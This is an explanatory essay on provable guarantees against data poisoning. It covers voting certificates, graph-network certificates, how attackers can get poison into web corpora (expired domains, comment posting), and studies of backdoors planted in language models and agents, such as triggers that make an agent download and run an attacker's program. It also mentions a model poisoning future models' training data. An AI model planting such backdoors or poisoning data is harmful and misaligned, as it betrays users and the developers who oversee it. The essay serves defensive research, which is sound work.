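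A certificate for replacing one example may not cover inserting one, because the proofs for replacement assume that each poisoned example takes the place of a clean one in the same batch. An inserted example could push every later example down a place and so change every batch. Assigning examples to batches by their content, as partition aggregation assigns them to parts, would confine the change to one batch.

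With the seed and the order fixed, the run is deterministic, so an attacker who knows both gains nothing by watching it.

Certificates based on the neural tangent kernel describe the average behaviour of very wide networks over random starting values, so they don't depend on a particular seed and are better suited to comparing designs. A defender who wants to know about one trained network of ordinary width can use the interval and mixed-integer methods, which apply to that network directly.

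### Graphs with few labels

Exact certificates are more practical when only a few examples have labels. This is common in graph data, such as scientific papers linked by citations. A graph neural network classifies each paper using its own features and those of the papers it is linked to, and may learn from only ten labelled papers per class.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used the neural tangent kernel to certify wide graph neural networks against altered features. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) then produced the first exact certificate for neural networks against flipped labels. Their mixed-integer program needs three binary variables per labelled example and can handle graphs of up to a few thousand nodes.

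Certified accuracy differed widely between designs. On a two-class version of the Cora-ML citation graph, where the attacker could flip one of the 20 labels, the most robust design kept a certified accuracy of 79%, another graph network kept 53%, and a network that ignored the links kept 23%. But the ranking changed from one dataset to the next, so a defender has to run the certificate on their own data rather than pick a robust design from a published list.

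Those figures treat each prediction separately, as if the attacker could choose a new set of labels to flip for every paper. Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated how many predictions a single attack could change at once. With four flipped labels, no prediction on Cora-ML was safe individually, yet any single attack was guaranteed to leave more than 40% of predictions unchanged in every design they plotted. The individual figure is relevant when the concern is an attack on a particular paper, and the collective figure when the attacker wants to do general damage.

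These methods leave the links untouched. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers attackers who can change nodes, features and links in any way, up to a budget. Dividing a graph into parts for a vote is difficult, though, because each part may have hardly any labels or links. Gosch, Chen and colleagues show in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) that standard partitioning fails for this reason on common graph datasets. They add predicted labels and artificial links to each part, which substantially improves the guarantees against flipped labels and altered links.

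### Attackers who respond during training

Some systems keep learning from data that arrive while they are in use, such as users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. An attacker can watch how the model responds and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. The future clean data are unknown, so nobody can calculate the whole run in advance, and a certificate for a fixed dataset doesn't apply.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) gives a way to bound the worst damage a dynamic attacker can do to a broad class of learning algorithms. The bound depends on the learner's settings, so before any data arrive, the defender can calculate it for different settings and choose how to balance accuracy on clean data against resistance to poison.

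## Guarantees and language models trained on web data

Most of the certificates described so far apply to datasets of at most a few hundred thousand examples. Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) mostly copied from the web. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison this stage, called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

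### Getting text into the corpus

By 2023, hundreds of papers had studied the effects of poisoned training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get such data into a dataset. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures from those addresses themselves. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which a stranger can buy and use to serve different pictures. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the 400 million images listed in LAION-400M for $60. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, changed how the trained model classified a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

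The new picture replaces one that the dataset's makers indexed years earlier, which in effect backdates it. Wang and Feizi's guarantee, which limits when an attack can start, would not cover this attack.

Wikipedia's moderators usually revert vandalism within minutes, but many training sets use snapshots of the site taken on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently.

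Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had exploited expired domains in this way and found none. They proposed that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, which would reveal any later change, and that Wikipedia randomise its snapshots or delay new edits. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied adopted the hashes.

Hashes don't stop someone who posts on pages that accept comments from the public. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of that text would reach a training set. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and simulated the attack on saved copies. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the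 filters for language and quality:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would therefore have to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate assumes that the attacker can post on every page with comments. The number would be higher if some sites require an account or moderate their comments.

### The near-constant count

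The target of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

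The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure and appears without any fine-tuning. The team measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. Models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200 when the data included 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The attack needed no more poisoned documents for the largest models than for the smallest, even though the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

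The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two further experiments. In one, the researchers resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned two chatbots to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing one chatbot's clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

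Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text they train on. They found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic fine-tuning.

### More complex behaviour

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Later experiments support this caution. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on clean data in three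 stages.

In the main experiment, roughly 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. The finished agent made 32 attempts at each prompt that contained the trigger. With the more effective of two triggers, a 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once on 92.7% of the prompts, and in 50.9% of individual attempts. The 92.7% figure fell to 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command and performed as well as unpoisoned ones, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

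With 250 documents, the attack failed on every prompt in all five settings that Hu and colleagues tried. With 2,500, it succeeded on 0% to 1.4% of prompts, and with 50,000, on 0.6% to 20.8%. They ran each of these settings only once, and even at the full dose the success rate varied widely between seeds. The results show that producing this behaviour takes far more poisoned documents than producing gibberish, but not whether the number needed stays constant as models grow.

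Other effects fade more in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues' result may differ because of the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning examples can correct a bias that affects ordinary replies, but they rarely contain a secret trigger.

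The fraction of poisoned data can still matter, and lowering it can unexpectedly strengthen the effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in response to requests that all mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, with requests that didn't mention Michael, the model answered 72% of prompts containing the name in German, and none of the others.

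Their explanation is that the model can't tell from the 5,000 lists alone whether German goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers. The ordinary lists rule out the task. The backdoor still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, so neither their number nor their fraction of the data is enough to predict the harm. A defender therefore can't judge suspicious data by training on them separately. A certificate for one dataset also doesn't carry over when the developer adds more data, even clean data.

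The poisoned fraction of the training data is the more natural measure for damage to a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses how performance on clean text declines as this fraction rises.

### What a fixed count means for a guarantee

Suppose that 250 documents, which totalled about 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' experiments, are enough to plant some backdoor at any scale. The fraction of the corpus that a guarantee must cover to rule out this attack then shrinks as the corpus grows, while the number of documents stays at 250.

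A voting certificate gives the number of poisoned documents that a prediction can withstand. Since each poisoned document can narrow the winner's lead by two votes, withstanding 250 takes at least 501 models, and with exactly 501, all of them must agree. The table shows how much text each model would get.

| Training text | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Text for each of 501 models |
|---|---|---|
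| 12 billion tokens (smallest model in the study) | 0.0035% | 24 million tokens |
| 260 billion tokens (largest model in the study) | 0.00016% | 519 million tokens |
| 15 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.000003% | 30 billion tokens |

If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, a growing corpus makes voting easier because each model gets more text. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a share of 519 million tokens suits a model with 26 million parameters, far smaller than a useful chatbot. A share of 30 billion tokens suits one with 1.5 billion parameters. Training 501 such models would take less computing than training one large model on all the text, but the developer would give up a model 500 times the size of each and would have to run all 501 for every reply.

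The lethal dose conjecture also implies that the best defence can tolerate more poisoned examples as the dataset grows. With ordinary training, tolerance doesn't seem to grow this way. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, doubling the clean text did not protect the smaller models.

It is also unclear how many poisoned documents a guarantee should cover. Someone who can place 250 comments can probably place 2,500, and a vote that withstands 2,500 needs 5,001 models. Withstanding the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would require about a million models, each trained on only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

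The defender also has to decide what counts as one document. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get a single page into the corpus could make that page longer. The extra length doesn't help if the defence takes a vote among models and each page is used to train only one of them. If the defender assigns whole websites to models, the owner of a website can change only one vote, however many pages the site has. But someone who posts comments on hundreds of sites can change hundreds of votes.

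Guarantees about average loss are weak here, as they are against other targeted attacks, because a model that misbehaves only when the trigger is present has almost the same average loss as a clean one.

Differential privacy can bound the effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents without a vote. If adding one document multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most A, adding 250 multiplies it by at most A^250, leaving aside the small constant δ. For A = 1.1, that is about 22 billion, so the bound is vacuous unless the backdoor is almost impossible without poison. For A = 1.01, it is about 12, so a backdoor with a one-in-a-million chance of arising from clean data would have at most about a 12-in-a-million chance after the attack. However, a smaller A requires more noise during training, which tends to make the model worse. The privacy guarantee must also apply to whole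 documents, and the developer can only estimate how likely the backdoor would be without poison.

### Certificates for generated text

Fine-tuning is easier to protect than pretraining because every model in a vote can start from the same pretrained model and needs few examples of its own. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted partition aggregation to this setting. Earlier certificates for text mostly covered classification, where models choose from a short list of labels.

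With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible replies of 100 tokens, so models will rarely produce identical text even when their replies mean the same thing. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so a certificate for the tenth token does not hold if poison can change the ninth. Ghitu and Wicker's basic method therefore has the models vote on one token at a time and all continue from the winning token. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it.

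A defence can guarantee stability, meaning that poison can't change the text at all, or validity, meaning that it can't produce a particular harmful text. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, and each poisoned example can change one vote. Ten models choose "Sorry", 9 choose "I" (as in "I can't help") and 1 chooses "Sure". One poisoned example could make "I" the winner, so the reply isn't stable, but it would still be a refusal. Five could raise "Sure" to only 6 votes, and the other two words would share the remaining 14, so at least one of them would have 7 or more. A sixth could produce a tie at 7, so the refusal is guaranteed against up to five poisoned examples.

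The largest experiment tested an agent that chooses which software tool to use. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a model with about a billion parameters, and the copies voted on which tool to use. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to add or delete at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to change the result. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

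Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster but lowered the accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

The guarantees were weaker for preference data, which record which of two replies people judged better. Developers use these data to make chatbots helpful and harmless. With 20 models in each vote, the researchers tested three types of model:

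| Guarantee against nine changed examples | Result for the three types of model |
|---|---|
| The first token can't change (basic vote) | 10% to 46% of prompts |
| The first token can't change (improved vote) | 42% to 62% of prompts |
| The first token can't become that of a given unsafe reply | 26% to 55% of prompts |

Even with the improved vote, the part of a reply that nine changed examples could not alter averaged only about one token, compared with about eight tokens for a single changed example. These figures are for each prompt separately. Ghitu and Wicker also calculated how many prompts in a batch of 100 a single attack could affect at once, and found that with nine changes, at least 92% would keep a safe first token.

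They also tried an existing attack that manipulated 10% of the preference data. It succeeded in up to 48.9% of cases against a single model but at most 5.7% against the vote. The certificates don't cover this much poison, so the result is empirical evidence about one attack.

### When the shared model is poisoned

These certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All 500 tool-choosing models started from the same pretrained model, which helps to explain why they agreed so often after only 100 examples each. If the pretrained model had contained a backdoor, all 500 copies could have inherited it and voted for the attacker's choice. The nearly unanimous vote would then produce a large certificate for the attacker's answer, correctly showing that poisoned fine-tuning examples had not caused it.

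This concern is realistic, since the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments survived three stages of clean fine-tuning. A developer who wants to certify the finished model must therefore cover pretraining as well. Partitioning the pretraining data would do this, but it would reduce quality as described above. Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors among the threats that remain open, because the attacker cannot alter the prompt under their threat model.

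### What developers say they do

In the system card for GPT-5.6, a report released with the model, OpenAI describes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions deduplication and classification as ways of cleaning training data. Such measures may remove much of the poison, but they are empirical defences. A certificate would also have to state how many poisoned documents the developer could miss without harm.

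Quality filters are not necessarily good at detecting poison. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Filters still make an attack more laborious, because one that catches 99% of poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must place from 250 to 25,000. Some pipelines also use a language model to rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

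Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model. A guarantee assumes the opposite order, where the defender commits to a training procedure and the attacker responds. Moving second helps the defender only if inspection finds the poison, and Clarke and colleagues' result suggests that inspecting each data source separately can miss it.

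Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to control what an agent can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment or requiring a person to approve risky commands. These controls can block a harmful command however much poisoned data the model was trained on, but they do less to stop a chatbot from producing misleading text.

In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers whether the model itself could poison the training data of future models. A model that helps prepare training data doesn't need a web crawler to collect its text, so a poisoning budget based on what outsiders can post would not cover this threat.

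## The argument for guarantees, premise by premise

Koh and colleagues called provable security the gold standard in one sentence and didn't argue for it at length. A full argument would need four premises:

1. Attackers adapt to defences.
2. Only a statement about every attack in a class survives adaptation.
3. The class can include the attacks that matter.
4. The resulting bounds are strong enough to use, at a cost the defender can bear.

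If all four premises hold, people should judge defences by their guarantees. Whether the premises hold depends largely on who is attacking and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Attackers in papers and attackers in the world

Researchers who attack published defences do adapt their attacks to them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs and another that broke 13 defences with adaptive attacks.

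Real attackers often manage with much less. The guide recounts a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, the researchers found 100 deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the most effective change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Researchers had worked out alterations that make software misread a stop sign, but a vandal could knock the sign over.

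The best-known poisoning attacks were also fairly crude. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that shares malware samples, causing it to misclassify the program. All these attacks exploited systems that kept learning after release. Vassilev and colleagues do not report that any of them were optimised, as the attacks on the Enron filters were.

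Attackers may be able to do more than this record shows, because people notice crude attacks and may miss subtle ones. Koh and colleagues also published the code for their attacks, so a spammer could run it without understanding the mathematics. The spammer would still need a good idea of the clean training data, which an outsider may lack.

NIST's publications give different impressions of how hard poisoning is. The 2025 guide calls such attacks difficult to mount in the real world because they require some control over training. When NIST announced an earlier edition, its co-author Alina Oprea said that most of the attacks it covered were fairly easy to mount and that a few dozen training samples could be enough for poisoning. Both can be true, since an attacker may need only a few samples but have no way to insert them. Inserting them is trivial, however, when the target is a spam filter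 that trains on incoming mail.

Attackers are most likely to adapt when they can try repeatedly and see the results. A spammer, for example, soon finds out whether a message arrived. An attacker who gets one chance to poison a dataset and never sees the finished model can prepare only for defences that are already public.

### What else survives an adaptive attacker

A guarantee by definition holds against an attacker who adapts, as long as the attacker stays within the threat model, but the claim that only guarantees do so is too strong. Adversarial training on altered inputs, in its usual form, has no proof behind it. Yet according to Gilmer and colleagues, by mid-2018 many researchers had tried and failed to break the best version on MNIST digits under the rules it was designed for. Vassilev and colleagues still name adversarial training as one of three types of defence that have proved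 resilient, and the other two come with proofs.

When Gilmer and colleagues altered the background of each picture but left the digit legible, the model with the same defence got every picture wrong. An attacker who knew nothing about the model could also fool it, usually within about six tries, by drawing a line across the image at random. A proof limited to small changes in each pixel would not have covered these attacks either.

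Abad and colleagues' review showed that poisoning defences have had less of this scrutiny. A long record of failed attacks would be good evidence that a defence works, but few defences have one.

A weak proof can also be less useful than a good test. Suppose defence A has a proof that no attack with 3% poison can push its error above 40%, but nobody has tested it. Defence B has no proof, but several teams spent a month attacking it without getting its error above 12%. A firm that expects ordinary spammers would probably do better with B. A's proof rules out errors above 40%, but it gives no reason to expect much lower errors under ordinary attacks.

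The firm would learn more by testing A as well. If simple attacks push its error to 35%, the bound is nearly tight and the defence is poor. If a month of determined attacks pushes its error no higher than 10%, A looks better than B, and its bound also limits the damage an undiscovered attack could do. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it, which is just as useful when the defence comes with a proof.

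Testing needs a threat model too. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a defence without one is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If its designers never say how much data the attacker may change, they can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic. Koh and colleagues wanted proofs partly to get a clear statement of what the attacker may do, but designers can provide that statement without a proof.

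A defender who can see an attack and retrain has less need for a guarantee. Gilmer and colleagues praise an earlier spam filter designed to withstand deliberate misspellings, which spammers commonly used at the time. A worst-case attacker would still have defeated it. Guarantees are more valuable when the defender might not notice the attack, as with a backdoor, or could not undo the harm.

### Threat models that leave out the real attack

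Gilmer and colleagues examined the rules that researchers set for attacks on trained models. In well over fifty papers, the attacker was given a random input and could change it only slightly, usually so that a person wouldn't notice. The team looked for a real product that these rules sensibly described and found no compelling example. People who stream a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is visibly cropped, and malware writers can change their code however they like, provided it still works.

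Their paper excludes poisoning, but its criticism also applies to certificates that limit how far each training image may move. A person who uploads pictures can usually upload any picture. The limit makes some sense if human inspectors reject anything odd, but inspectors don't measure straight-line distance between images. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change under the usual measures, so an attacker could get past the inspectors with a change the guarantee doesn't cover.

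Threat models that limit only the number of poisoned examples are easier to justify, because they let the attacker write anything and the defender may be able to enforce the limit. If a website lets each account contribute at most five training examples, a guarantee against 500 examples covers an attacker with 100 accounts. The defender then has to ask how many accounts one person could open, a question fraud teams already deal with.

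Nobody can enforce an assumption about clean data in this way. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. The researchers who proved it then built a defence on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. An attacker who knows about this assumption has a reason to plant a weaker backdoor.

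A guarantee about training data also leaves other routes of attack open. An attacker might tamper with the training code or the random numbers used in training, or steal an administrator's password. Provable security against data poisoning could make these other routes more attractive, but that is no reason to leave training data open to attack.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that certificates may provide "security theater". They write mainly about altered inputs, where a certified answer can still be wrong because somebody has already tampered with the input. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other precautions. They also say certificates can help attackers by showing where attacks can't succeed. In a voting defence, for example, an attacker who could see the vote counts would know which predictions were closest to changing.

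They accept the objection that partial protection is still protection, but argue that the false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. That is a prediction about how people behave, and they offer no study of users misled by a certificate. The risk of false confidence is still a good reason to publish the poisoning budget and the assumptions next to every certified figure.

### The price of a bound

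Some bounds are vacuous, and many of the useful ones come with lower accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues argue that lower accuracy itself weakens security, because an attacker can send ordinary inputs and wait for a mistake. Suppose a defence raises the share of spam that a filter misses from 3% to 6%. A spammer with no knowledge of machine learning could then send ten quite different messages and have a 46% chance of getting at least one through, up from 26%.

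Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his co-authors on this point and said so in the text. He thought that the frequency of errors matters, but so does whether an attacker can easily find an error and repeat it. A backdoor is an error of this kind because the attacker can trigger it at will, so a defender might reasonably accept an increase of several percentage points in ordinary error to rule it out.

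For some attacks, no useful bound may exist. Vassilev and colleagues report an impossibility result for attacks on a subpopulation, a small group of similar inputs. An extreme case shows why. If 20 of a company's 10,000 training messages concern one supplier, an attacker can add 20 similar messages with the opposite label. A learner with no other information can't distinguish the genuine messages from the attacker's.

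The other drawback of guarantees is the computation they require. Vassilev and colleagues note that industries such as avionics have long used mathematical verification, but mainly where regulations require it, because it is expensive. They also point out that a more robust but less accurate defence is not simply an improvement. Somebody has to decide how much accuracy to trade for robustness, and a proof does not settle how much is acceptable.

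### What cryptographers learned about proofs

Cryptography is the obvious precedent. Its researchers routinely offer a security proof with a new protocol, and many of them think this practice turned their field from an art into a science.

Most of these proofs are conditional. They show that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a problem experts believe to be hard, such as factoring a very large number. Vassilev and colleagues write that modern cryptography often relies on information-theoretic security, which holds however much computing power the attacker has. The proofs behind widely used public-key systems are weaker. Voting certificates against poisoning meet the information-theoretic standard, because counting votes doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power.

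The mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes argued in *Another look at "provable security"* (2007) that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to security and leads to misleading papers. They did not want to abandon proofs, and their later overview, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), says that proofs make designers more precise and rule out whole categories of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the remaining attacks. They would prefer the word "argument" to "proof", because non-specialists expect to be able to question an argument but feel they must accept a proof.

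One of their examples is Bluetooth. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, given by two numbers, x and y. Both devices then display a short check number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 a researcher published a "rigorous proof of security" for this procedure. The proof assumed that the check number depended on the whole of each point, but in real devices it depended only on x. Nine years later, two other researchers described an attacker who sits between the devices and changes each y to zero. The check numbers still match, and in a quarter of attempts the devices end up with a key that the attacker knows. The attack worked on all Bluetooth implementations.

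That proof covered a slightly different protocol from the one in people's phones. Similarly, the Sever algorithm in the theorem differs from the program its designers tested, although they were open about this.

Another example shows how a proof can make a system less safe. The designer of a key-agreement protocol left out a step that checks the other party's key, because the proof did not seem to need it. An older protocol had included that step to stop a known attack. The proof was flawed, and some versions of the new protocol were open to the same attack. A machine-learning team could make the same mistake by dropping its filters and monitoring once it had a certificate.

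Koblitz and Menezes also describe cryptographic proofs that are correct but, like vacuous bounds, too loose to guarantee anything at the key sizes people use.

### No key to separate defender from attacker

The comparison fails at an important point, because in encryption the user has a secret key that the attacker lacks. Reading a message is quick with the key, but without it the attacker faces the hard problem. The user can also get a large safety margin by lengthening the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try and hardly slows the user down.

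Someone who trains a model on outside data has no secret mark to distinguish the clean examples, and the training procedure treats clean and poisoned data alike. Machine learning has no standard assumption under which it is easy for the defender to train a good model but hard for the attacker to corrupt it. The known hardness results mostly apply to the defender's problem of finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes. A guarantee therefore has to rest on a limit on how much the attacker can poison or on some property of the clean data.

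Safety margins also cost far more, since doubling the poison that a vote can withstand roughly halves the data for each model.

The assumptions behind guarantees against poisoning also get less scrutiny than those in cryptography. Mathematicians have tried for decades to factor large numbers quickly, and their failure is evidence for everyone who relies on the problem being hard. An assumption about the variance of one company's email matters only to that company, so nobody else is likely to check it.

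Cryptography can solve part of the problem. A digital signature can show who supplied an example and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the supplier was honest. Proofs can also help an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe work on provably undetectable backdoors, which a malicious company could plant in a model it trains for someone else.

### Three readings of "gold standard"

Provable security could be the standard in the sense that a proof is the best kind of evidence. This is true for a single claim, such as "no attacker who adds 3% poison can push the error above 10%", because no number of failed attacks could establish it. But a proof and a test rarely concern the same claim. A proof that 25 added emails can't change a prediction, for example, is about a different claim than a test in which 124 added emails did little damage. Neither is better evidence in general, so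 a defender has to consider which is closer to the threat.

The standard could also mean that nobody should deploy a system without a guarantee. This would rule out nearly every model trained on outside data, and official guidance does not call for it. The NIST guide is voluntary and does not recommend an acceptable level of risk. It says that many defences lack provable guarantees, but that testing remains useful because it can make a successful attack too difficult for most would-be attackers. It adds that high-stakes uses may need measures beyond testing. A legal requirement for a certificate would also be easy to meet without much benefit, since a certificate against a single poisoned example would satisfy it. A useful rule would also have to specify how many poisoned examples the certificate must cover and how accurate the model must be.

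The reading closest to the original sentence is that provable security is a goal for research. Koh and colleagues encourage more work in that direction and expect plenty of room for improvement in both theory and practice. Weak bounds are not an objection to pursuing that goal. Vassilev and colleagues take much the same view of certified defences against poisoning. They call the results encouraging and want researchers to extend them to more complex models and more general assumptions about data.

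A research goal can still lead to work that doesn't help with the wider problem. The study of small changes to images began partly as a toy problem, chosen because results were easy to measure, and researchers hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the clear rules attracted a great many papers, but the best solutions optimised the measure directly and did not seem to help against other kinds of attack. Research on certificates for a few altered pictures in CIFAR-10 could have the same problem.

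### A filter or a vote for spam

A firm that trains its own spam classifier on 4,137 emails, the size of the Enron training set, can use either a sanitization filter that researchers have tested or a voting ensemble with a certificate.

In the Enron tests, adding 124 poisoned emails, equal to 3% of the training data, raised the filtered classifier's error from 3% to about 10% in older attacks and to 24% in the strongest one.

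The firm would need 249 models to guarantee even a unanimous prediction against 124 added emails. Each model would learn from about 17 emails, which is very little for a task with thousands of words. With 51 models, each would get about 81 emails, but the certificate could cover at most 25 added emails, or 0.6% of the training set. The firm would also have to measure the ensemble's accuracy for itself, since accuracy on images is a poor guide to accuracy on spam.

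This firm should probably choose the filter and add some ordinary precautions. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks on overall accuracy usually show up in standard performance figures. The firm can test each new version on messages its own staff have collected and labelled, and go back to last week's version if the error jumps. This check would catch a dictionary attack but not an attack on one supplier's emails, and the filter offers no guarantee against that either.

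An email provider with ten million labelled messages could train 2,001 models on about 5,000 messages each, so each model would have more training data than the smaller firm has in total. If 1,801 of them classify a message as legitimate and 200 classify it as spam, no attacker can reverse the result by adding 800 messages or fewer.

That would not have stopped the people who sent millions of emails to Gmail. The provider can do better by assigning all messages from one verified domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, to the same model. The certificate then covers 800 domains instead of 800 messages, so an attacker would need at least 801 domains to overturn the vote. If a domain costs $10, that would cost at least $8,010. A few domains send a large share of all mail, so the training data would be divided unevenly among the models, which might make some of them worse.

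Whether the ensemble is worth its cost depends on how often attacks happen. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation of this type for altered images, in which one defence was worth its lost accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. For the provider, suppose that the filter has the Enron error rates. Suppose also that the ensemble gets 5% of messages wrong without an attack, and that its certificates guarantee an error of at most 14% during one. If p is the share of weeks with a strong attack, the average error rates in per cent are:

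filter: 3 + 21p

ensemble: at most 5 + 9p

The two are equal when p is one-sixth, so the ensemble is better if strong attacks occur in more than one week in six. This comparison may understate the case for the ensemble, because its error cannot exceed 14%, while a new attack might push the filter's error above 24%. But if attackers never do better than the older attacks, which reached 10%, these figures give no reason to prefer the ensemble. The provider should also give more weight to legitimate mail that ends up in the spam folder, since losing an important message usually does more harm than seeing an unwanted one.

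The average doesn't reflect the risk to a contractor whose rival wants a bid to disappear. The ensemble has an advantage here because, unlike the filter, it can certify individual messages. Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable information a certification method now gives a user is that a certificate is missing. The provider can use that information by sending messages whose votes are too close to certify to an "unsure" folder, like the one in SpamBayes, for a person to check.

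The provider can keep the filter and still get the certificate if each model filters only its own share of the messages. An added message then still affects only one vote, and the guarantee holds whether or not the filter catches anything. If the provider filtered all ten million messages together, poison could move the filter's cut-offs, change every model's training data and break the proof. A list of useful words drawn up from the whole dataset would cause the same problem.
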